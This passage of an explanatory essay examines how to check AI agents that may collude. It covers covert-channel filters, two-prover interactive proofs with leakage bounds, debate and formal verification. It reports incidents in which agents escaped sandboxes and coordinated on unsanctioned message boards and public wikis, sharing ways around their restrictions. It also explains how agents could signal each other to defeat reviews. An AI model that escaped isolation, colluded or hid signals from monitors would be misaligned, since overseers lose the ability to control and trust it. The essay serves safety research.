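The proofs are also slow. With a proof for every message, a typical turn took 27.5 seconds, so an exchange of 100 messages would take about 46 minutes. Proving only about one message in six avoids most of the delay but leaves the others with weaker checks.

An outside auditor could check a random sample of accepted messages afterwards. If 1% of them were invalid, a sample of 300 would miss all the invalid ones about 5% of the time. But if the agents sent a single invalid message among 100,000, a sample of that size would miss it 99.7% of the time.

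A company can also measure how much capacity remains instead of proving a limit. Metere (2026), in *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress*, tested a filter for agents' outgoing messages. The test used senders and receivers built for known covert channels, and calculated the mutual information between the bits sent and received. On default settings, the filter removed 60% of the text channels' capacity on average. It closed some channels completely and left others fully open, though it flagged every attempt to use the open ones. With every stage enforced, the filter removed all the measured capacity.

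Metere, whose company makes the filter, says the default is weaker because strict filtering can rewrite or block legitimate messages, such as long blocks of code. A and B would exchange messages of that kind. The timing channel closed only when messages were released on a fixed schedule, which delayed them. Rounding the sending times left about a fifth of the channel open.

A measured capacity of zero shows only that the tested senders and receivers failed to pass information. A superhuman agent might use a channel that nobody thought to test. Metere also concedes that an agent can always leak one bit by choosing whether to send a message.

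Even if B can only approve or reject, it can still send A some information. If B reviews 50 changes a day and A learns whether B approved each one, B can pass A up to 50 bits a day. The Orange Book's threshold for auditing, one bit every ten seconds, is about 170 times that rate.

### What happened to isolation in 2026

Isolation failed in two incidents in 2026, which showed how easily people can be wrong about which agents can communicate. The incidents provide little evidence about mutual review, because the agents weren't set to check each other. They also provide little evidence about what agents could do with a single hidden bit, because these agents exchanged thousands of messages in fairly plain language.

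The agents behind the July attack on Hugging Face were taking a test of hacking skills. According to OpenAI's technical report, they worked in sandboxes, which are computing environments isolated from the company's internal infrastructure and the public internet. OpenAI gave them controlled access to software packages. Wijk and colleagues report that the company launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them got around their isolation and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board between 8 and 13 July.

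Most of the tens of thousands of agents never took part, but those that made contact coordinated quickly. Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. They soon had standard ways to identify themselves, ask questions and reply. This fits Schroeder de Witt's claim that agents readily find shared conventions, but about 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of one model, so the attack is weak evidence about more varied groups. Wijk and colleagues think the group also achieved things that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably couldn't have achieved alone. Isolating the agents would therefore have been worthwhile if it had worked.

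People at OpenAI noticed parts of the activity well before the attack.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board |
| 27 June | Responders to an alert found agents using a board during a test and advised that the test didn't need to stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI took the affected service offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumed the tests |
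| 8 July | Agents set up a new board |
| 19 July | OpenAI detected suspicious activity |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected it to the Hugging Face attack and began to contain it |

In early July, the leaders responsible for incident response didn't realise that the message board existed or how significant it was. OpenAI had wiped the earlier board by 6 July and closed the weaknesses it knew about, but two days later the agents found another way to communicate. OpenAI didn't notice the new board until it had existed for 11 days.

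The agents may have learned this behaviour in training. OpenAI reports that most of the activity came from a research model it had trained while agents could use an earlier board. A company that wants to keep A and B apart would therefore have to isolate them during training as well as in use.

Outsiders discovered the other incident. In September 2026, Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen published *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, about DseWiki, a German programming site that anyone can edit. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports that agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's had posted 18,000 messages there over six weeks. They used 3,700 different names, but the number of agents is less certain.

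In *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, Willison (2026) explains that the agents were working on a web research benchmark and supposedly had only controlled access to the web. OpenAI didn't intend them to write to the public internet, according to tbreak (2026), relaying a Reuters report. They first tried to edit German wikis on 11 May and first succeeded on 24 May. In June they began addressing one another, pooling answers and sharing ways around their restrictions.

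Anyone could have read these messages on the public site, yet the researchers' report didn't appear until September. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI had kept quiet about the activity for weeks. Volunteers then found agents' messages on other sites, according to *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (Axios, 2026). A news report carried by Euronext says Von Arx's group counted credible signs of agent activity on 23 previously unreported sites, but she warned that all the estimates were incomplete and said, "We have no idea how much is out there." Anyone using Tailor's formula to calculate a limit for these agents would probably have left those sites out of r.

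## Proof systems that hold against provers of unlimited ability

A company can rarely be sure it has found every path between A and B, so it would help to have a check that weakens by only a known amount when a few bits leak. Theoretical computer scientists have studied suitable checks since the 1980s. They wanted to know what a weak computer could verify with help from a far stronger, untrusted one, so they assumed no limit on the stronger computer's ability in their proofs.

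The weak computer is the verifier and the strong one is the prover. The prover makes a claim, and the verifier asks questions about it and then accepts or rejects it. An honest prover should be able to get a true claim accepted. The soundness error is the highest chance that any prover, however able, has of getting a false claim accepted.

*Multi-Prover Interactive Proofs* (Ben-Or, Goldwasser and colleagues, 1988) gives the verifier two provers to question. The provers can agree on any strategy beforehand, but once the questioning starts, they can't exchange messages or see each other's questions. Ben-Or and colleagues compare them to two suspects who have worked hard on a joint alibi before the police question them in separate rooms.

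Unlike most of the safeguards above, this one assumes that the provers are working together against the verifier. Nobody has to make them rivals, check that their goals differ, or hope that one will report the other.

### The colouring test

A network consists of points, some of which are joined by lines. The provers claim they can colour every point red, green or blue so that no line joins two points of the same colour. Finding such a colouring can be extremely hard for a large network, and many other claims can be translated into colouring problems.

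A network of four points with a line between every pair has six lines. With only three colours, two of the points must share a colour, so the claim is false. The verifier can test it in rounds. In each round, it tosses a coin to choose between two tests:

- **Same point.** It asks both provers for the colour of one randomly chosen point, and their answers must match.
- **Two ends.** It picks a random line and asks each prover for the colour of one end, and their answers must differ.

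Each prover is told only the name of a point, so it can't tell which test it is in. The provers' best strategy is to agree beforehand on a colour for every point. If they both use the same colours and only one line has the same colour at both ends, they pass every same-point test and fail one in six of the two-ends tests, so the verifier catches them in 1/12 of rounds. If their colours differ at even one point, they fail at least a quarter of the same-point tests, so the verifier catches them in at least 1/8 of rounds. Choosing between several plans at random doesn't help, because the average success rate of the plans can't be higher than that of the best one.

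The provers therefore survive a round at most 11/12 of the time. With fresh questions each round, they survive 319 rounds with probability at most (11/12)³¹⁹, just under 2⁻⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion.

Now suppose they can confer during the questioning. If the verifier has asked both about the same point, both answer red. If it has asked about different points, one answers red and the other blue. They pass every round, even though no valid colouring exists.

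The provers may even confer between rounds, as long as they can't do so during one. Babai, Fortnow and Lund make the same point in *Non-Deterministic Exponential Time Has Two-Prover Interactive Protocols* about a test in which the verifier asks one prover a long list of questions, then asks the other prover one of them, chosen at random. The chance of catching a lie in each round doesn't depend on what the provers told each other before it.

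### Why predicting each other does not help

Capable systems might coordinate without exchanging a message, which is a problem for most of the other safeguards. The two-prover test already accounts for this. The provers may be copies that think alike, programs that have read each other's code, or strangers that settle on the same obvious convention. In every case they end up with some plan for answering each possible question, and the calculation above covers every such plan. Even a prover that understands the other perfectly can't work out the other's question, because the verifier chose it at random after separating them.

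The verifier's questions have to be unpredictable to the provers. Software often produces "random" numbers by applying a formula to a short starting value. A prover of unlimited ability could work out that value from earlier questions and predict the later ones. The verifier would therefore need a physical source of randomness that the provers cannot see or influence.

Provers that share entangled particles are another exception. Without communicating, they can match their answers more closely than any plan made in advance would allow. A test that is sound against ordinary provers may therefore fail against entangled ones, but researchers have designed other tests that account for entanglement.

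### What a leaked bit costs

Suppose two provers leak c bits to each other during the questioning and then get a false claim accepted with probability p. Two provers that can't leak anything can try to imitate them by tossing c coins before the questioning and treating the results as a guess at the bits they would have exchanged. Each prover acts as if those bits had been exchanged, and gives up if the guess doesn't match a bit it would have sent.

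The guess is right with probability 2⁻ᶜ, and when it is, the second pair does exactly what the first pair would have done. It therefore succeeds with a probability of at least 2⁻ᶜ × p. But no pair that can't communicate can beat the soundness error, s. So 2⁻ᶜ × p ≤ s, which means that

p ≤ 2ᶜ × s.

Each leaked bit at most doubles the chance of cheating. For a test with a soundness error of 2⁻⁴⁰, the limits are:

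| Bits leaked | Highest chance that a false claim passes |
|---|---|
| 0 | about 1 in a trillion |
| 10 | about 1 in a billion |
| 20 | about 1 in a million |
| 30 | about 0.1% |
| 40 | no guarantee |

Asadi, Hasegawa and Le Gall (2026), in *Multi-Prover Interactive Proof Systems with Leakage*, use this argument to show that two-prover proofs keep their power when the provers can exchange a limited number of bits, whichever bits they choose to leak. That largely answers Schroeder de Witt's worry that a strategic sender will use its one bit to send the most damaging fact, since even the best-chosen bit can at most double the chance that cheating succeeds.

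But the soundness error has to be small to begin with. In a single round of the four-point test, one leaked bit lets the provers cheat without ever being caught. They prepare two colourings, each with only one bad line, which joins points 1 and 2 in the first colouring and points 3 and 4 in the second. The first prover signals the second colouring if the verifier asks it about point 1 or 2, and the first colouring otherwise, so the verifier never checks the bad line in the colouring they use.

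The provers would need 319 bits to cheat this way through all 319 rounds. With 40 bits, they could cheat safely in 40 rounds, and their chance of surviving the other 279 would be about three in 100 billion. The formula gives no guarantee at 40 bits because it also has to cover attacks that nobody has thought of.

The verifier can make up for leakage by asking more questions. About eight extra rounds of the four-point test halve the soundness error, which offsets one leaked bit. Asadi and colleagues prove something similar for tests that ask all the questions at once. The provers' answers must then be longer, but only in proportion to the number of leaked bits the test should tolerate. In the example based on Tailor's formula, 20 messages could reveal at most 42 bits. Even with that much leakage, a test with a soundness error of 2⁻⁶² would give a false claim only about a one in a million chance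 of passing.

No test of this kind works if one prover can leak a message as long as its question to the other, because it can then forward the whole question and the two provers in effect become one. Agents with a working message board, like those behind the Hugging Face attack, could do that easily.

Provers can also pass messages through the verifier. Crépeau and Yang (2017), in *Multi-Prover Interactive Proofs*, found that some published protocols allow this, which puts those protocols' claims of soundness in serious doubt. It could happen, for example, if the verifier's question to one prover depends on the other's answer. Babai and colleagues exclude timing signals by definition, and note that a fixed message schedule has the same effect.

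### Two provers 60 metres apart

In *Experimental relativistic zero-knowledge proofs*, Alikhani, Brunner and colleagues (2020) ran a colouring test with real devices on a network of 588 points and 1,097 lines. They placed two provers 60 metres apart, each with a verifier beside it. Light takes 200 nanoseconds to cover that distance, and each exchange of question and answer took at most 192 nanoseconds, so neither prover could have learned the other's question in time by any physical means.

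Their version also keeps the colouring secret. For every point, the provers agree on two numbers, each 0, 1 or 2, whose sum gives the colour (counting 3 as 0 and 4 as 1). Each verifier asks for either the first or the second number at both ends of a line. If the two verifiers ask about the same line but for different numbers, they add the answers and check that the colours differ. If they ask for the same number at a shared point, the answers must match. Each round reveals at most the colours at the two ends of one line, and the provers randomly swap the colours before each round, so the verifiers learn nothing that helps them find the full colouring.

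With 5 × 1,097 × k rounds, the chance of cheating successfully is at most e⁻ᵏ. Alikhani and colleagues chose k = 100, which takes about half a million rounds, and finished in about one second. Since e⁻¹⁰⁰ is about 2⁻¹⁴⁴, the leakage formula still limits that chance to about 2⁻⁴⁴ after 100 leaked bits. The guarantee is almost gone after 144 leaked bits, which is only about one bit in every 3,800 rounds.

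The limit applies to provers that do not share entanglement. When the experiment was published, nobody knew whether the test was also secure against provers that do. A variant with a third prover was provably secure against them, but under the analysis available then it needed about 2 × 10¹⁸ rounds, which would have taken thousands of years.

AI reviewers are far too slow for this kind of isolation. If an AI needs a minute to answer, the provers have to be 18 million kilometres apart, nearly 50 times the distance to the Moon. But the AIs could do the hard work beforehand and load their answers into simple devices, which then only have to look them up. The provers in the experiment were programmable chips that worked out each answer in 8 nanoseconds. The company would still have to make sure the devices can't communicate in any other way, but that is much easier than confining an AI with access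 to the company's network.

### Proofs from a single prover

If the company has only one AI, or can't separate two, it can still use an interactive proof. Suppose A claims that no combination of 100 yes-or-no inputs makes its program pay twice. There are 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, far too many to try. Babai and colleagues describe how a verifier can check such a claim by converting it into an arithmetic formula whose value is 0 for every safe combination and positive for every unsafe one. The claim is then true exactly when the formula's values over all combinations add up to 0.

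The verifier can't compute that sum either, so it makes A justify the claimed total one input at a time. A states a formula for how the total depends on the first input when that input can be any number. The verifier checks that the formula's values at 0 and 1 add up to the claimed total, then picks a random number for the first input and asks A to justify the formula's value at that number. They do the same for each of the other inputs. Once every input has a number, the verifier can compute the original formula's value at those numbers by itself.

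If the claimed total is wrong, A must state a wrong formula in the first round to get past the check. Two different formulas of degree d (the highest power in them) agree at no more than d numbers, so a random number almost always leaves A with another false value to justify. With m inputs and N numbers to choose from, A escapes detection with probability at most dm/N. For 100 inputs, a degree of 10 and 2⁵⁰ numbers, that is less than one in a trillion.

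As with a line-by-line proof, A has no second AI to collude with, so the verifier doesn't need to isolate anything. With one prover, the verifier can check any claim that a computer could settle using a moderate amount of memory, but Babai and colleagues showed that two separated provers let it also check claims whose written proofs would be exponentially long.

These results do not guarantee anything about how useful the AIs will be. An honest prover may have to do an enormous amount of work to prove a true claim, in this example possibly adding up 2¹⁰⁰ values, which no real AI can do, however superhuman. So it is safe to assume that a lying prover has unlimited ability, but not that an honest one does.

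### What refereed delegation and debate assume

Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2011) developed refereed delegation, in which a customer gives the same computation to two or more servers. If two servers report different results, the customer finds the first step where their records differ and does that step itself. It searches by repeatedly halving the stretch in dispute, so a dispute over a billion steps takes about 30 questions. One honest server is enough, however many others lie. But if all the servers report the same wrong result, as copies of one model easily could, there is no dispute and the customer accepts it. The practical version also uses cryptography to stop servers from changing their records partway through, and a server of unlimited ability could break that cryptography.

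The theory of debate depends on the debaters competing. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) showed that if both debaters play perfectly, a judge with little computing power can settle any question that a computer could settle with a moderate amount of memory. A debater facing a false claim always has a winning line of attack. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) reduced the computing that the honest debater needs, so that it can win with a moderate amount against an opponent that uses vastly more.

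The same three researchers proposed prover-estimator debate in 2025 to deal with a debater that splits a false claim into so many parts that its opponent can't find the faulty one. One AI breaks the claim into parts, and the other estimates how likely each part is to be true, so it doesn't have to find the fault. All of these theorems describe a game in which one side's gain is the other's loss, so they don't apply if the opponent doesn't want to win.

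| Scheme | What it assumes about the AIs | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof, checked line by line | Nothing | A formal claim and a sound checker |
| Interactive proof, one prover | Nothing | The same, and unpredictable questions |
| Interactive proof, two provers | They exchange few bits during questioning | The same as for one prover, and isolation |
| Refereed delegation | At least one is honest | A precisely defined computation |
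| Debate | They really compete | A judge able to settle the last step |

A single prover facing random questions can establish the same range of claims as a debate between perfect players, but the arithmetic method it uses needs the claim as an explicit formula. In a debate, a person can settle the last step by judgement, so people can also use debate for questions such as whether a plan is wise, where no proof can replace an honest opponent.

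### Removing room for hidden signals

Two-prover proofs tolerate only a small leak, so it matters how much information the provers can hide in the messages they are allowed to send. Lepinski, Micali and shelat (2005) studied this problem in *Collusion-Free Protocols* for games such as poker played over a network, where two players who secretly share their hands have a large advantage. Secure protocols need random numbers, and a player that chooses its own can hide a message in the choice. Nobody can detect such messages reliably, so Lepinski and colleagues set out to make them impossible.

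In their method, the players settle every random number they will need before anyone has seen a card, so they have nothing about their hands to signal. After that, each player has exactly one acceptable message for each move it could make. Every message comes with a proof that the player followed the rules, and only one proof is acceptable. If a player sends anything else, the honest players stop the game.

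Before play starts, the players must also give each other secret numbers in sealed envelopes, so that no player's accomplice knows the secrets that player will use. This works only if at least one player is honest and puts in a number that the others can't predict. Lepinski and colleagues proved that the method works for every game with a finite number of stages and publicly visible moves. They also proved that dropping any of these requirements, including the envelopes, leaves some games with no collusion-free protocol.

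Players can still signal through their moves. A poker player who may replace any combination of their five cards has 32 options, so the choice can carry up to five bits. The players can also agree on a strategy beforehand, or signal by coughing or by timing their messages.

These gaps matter a great deal in ordinary code review, where A has far more than 32 programs to choose from and may share a convention with B from training. A collusion-free protocol would be more useful in a two-prover proof, which already allows for prior agreement and requires only that little information leak during questioning. But the protocol's protection depends on the AIs being unable to solve certain cryptographic problems, so it doesn't hold against AIs of unlimited ability.

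### The claim somebody has to write down

These proofs are only as useful as the formal claims they establish. The claim that A's program never pays the same invoice twice is true of a program that never pays anyone, and of one that pays the right amount into the wrong account. The company can add further requirements, but A can still choose any program that satisfies them, including one that does harm in a way nobody thought to rule out. A superhuman A would probably be very good at finding such a program.

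Payment rules are fairly easy to write down, but there is no agreed formal definition of "safe for people". In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan for a British research programme on mathematical guarantees for AI, Ammann suggests specifications such as an upper limit on the probability of a harmful outcome compared with doing nothing. To prove that a system meets such a specification, people need a list of harmful outcomes and a mathematical model of the part of the world the system affects. If the model is wrong, the system can still do harm even when the proof is valid. Ammann also treats the acceptable level of risk as partly a social question, since the people affected may disagree about it.

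She expects that as AIs take over finding proofs, trust will rest mainly on the specifications and the assumptions around them, so one part of the programme develops tools that show people counterexamples and hidden assumptions. Companies will be tempted to have AIs write the specifications too. If A drafts the requirements and B reviews them, the two could again collude, this time over what is to be proved.

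A proof also applies to a mathematical description of a program, so someone has to confirm that the company is running that program, on hardware nobody has tampered with. Ammann says anything her planned database accepts as a theorem would be true "modulo the proof checker and its axioms", so those have to be sound as well.

### Verified software and AI-written proofs

Formal proofs have worked well for small, critical pieces of software. Ammann cites a programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, that tested verified components, including the core of an operating system, on real systems such as a manned helicopter. The components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers. Such proofs used to take so much work that people rarely attempted them for large systems.

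AIs may now do much of that work. In November 2025 the journal *Nature* published a Google DeepMind study of an AI that learned to write machine-checked proofs of olympiad problems. That month, the British programme, which the government research agency ARIA funds, dropped its plan to spend £18 million on specialised AIs and moved the money to open-source tools for writing and checking proofs. The programme's director at the time, David Dalrymple, expected ordinary frontier models to acquire many of the necessary skills soon anyway, according to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025).

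The programme has also lowered its political ambitions. The original 2024 plan was to build agreement that developers should deploy powerful AI only through a verifiable "gatekeeper". Ammann, who now directs the programme, considers timely international agreement on this less likely. The programme now concentrates on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity, and is due to end in late 2027. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for links between parts of critical infrastructure, such as power grids. This seems sensible because people can specify fairly exactly which traffic a firewall should let through.

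Dalrymple's approach relies on algorithms, such as branch and bound, that an AI can speed up but can't cause to give a wrong answer. Suppose engineers want to know whether any combination of demand and weather could overload a power line. The algorithm divides the possible conditions into groups and uses a fixed rule to compute an upper limit on the load in each group. It discards a group if the limit is below the danger level and otherwise divides it further. An AI suggests where to divide. Good suggestions can cut the search from years to minutes. Bad ones only slow it down, because the fixed rule never discards a group that contains an overload.

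He sees little chance that AIs could use this role to coordinate with each other or gain power. That seems right for a yes-or-no question about a power line. But when the algorithm has to produce a plan or a program, several results may pass the check, and the AI's suggestions can influence which one people get.

An AI could also fail to produce a proof. People might then be unable to tell whether the claim was false, the problem was too hard, or the AI wasn't trying. A company under pressure to ship might use the unproven code anyway. Ammann accepts that how much people can gain from using AIs in this work still depends on how aligned and reliable the AIs are.
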